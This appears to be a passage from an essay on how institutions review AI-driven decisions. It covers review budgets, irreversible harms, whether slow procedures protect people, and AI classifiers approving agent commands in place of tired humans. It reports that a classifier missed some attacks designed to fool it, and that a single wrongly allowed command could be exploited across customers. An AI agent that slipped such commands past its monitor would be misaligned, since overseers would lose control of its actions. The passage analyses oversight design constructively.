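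Review budgets should grow with the number of decisions. In the example above, reviewing ten times as many drafts for 100 hours each would take 40,000 hours. If the department cannot pay for that, it should issue fewer drafts or openly accept less scrutiny. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

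Careful human review is scarce, so institutions should reserve it mainly for acts that are hard to reverse. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that high-stakes decisions may need a second reviewer or a senior manager, and that organisations should record and analyse cases where people overrule the AI. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Deciding what counts as reversible is difficult. Even if an agency restores a man's health coverage a month later, it cannot undo any harm from his going without insulin in the meantime.

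### Does slowness still protect people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect existing institutions to slow AI's effects considerably. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work, which may take decades. Safety requirements slow adoption further in high-risk fields, which gives people time to notice problems and adapt.

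The software company's experience partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools, yet it took ten months to double output, and the gain in its older code was small and could have been chance. But over the same months it moved much of its reviewing to software, so AI weakened the procedure that might have slowed it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a software company can change its own review process, while a hospital or an aircraft maker needs a regulator's permission. That is a good answer where the law fixes the procedure, but a much weaker one where a manager can waive it.

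Others think people will bypass slow institutions, or that these institutions will leave serious harms uncorrected. The programmers who switched off permission requests are evidence for the first concern. Delay also does more harm if AI creates new dangers faster than a regulator can respond, which strengthens Bagley's complaint that procedure protects the status quo.

People mostly bypassed a check that kept interrupting them over harmless commands. They have less reason to avoid a rare check on a dangerous act, and designers can make that check impossible to skip, as Citigroup eventually did with very large orders. When a harm is urgent, a regulator could act first under a rule that expires unless the regulator completes a full review.

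Others expect AI reviewers to do better than tired people. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that they already can for routine commands, even allowing for the company's interest in the result. The classifier was as reliable late in a session as at the start. A person who approves hundreds of requests a day provides little protection, and keeping her in place may create false confidence.

But that experiment compared the classifier with people doing a tedious job badly, not with an expert who had two hours to examine one important decision. The classifier also did slightly worse against attacks that the testing company Apollo Research designed to fool it, missing 12% at first and 7% after improvements. A shared classifier also creates a larger common-cause failure, because an attacker who finds a command it wrongly allows may be able to use that command against every customer, while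 tired people miss different things at different times. This is a strong reason to keep a human check on the few actions that could do great and irreversible damage, provided the person has enough time and can see something the classifier did not.
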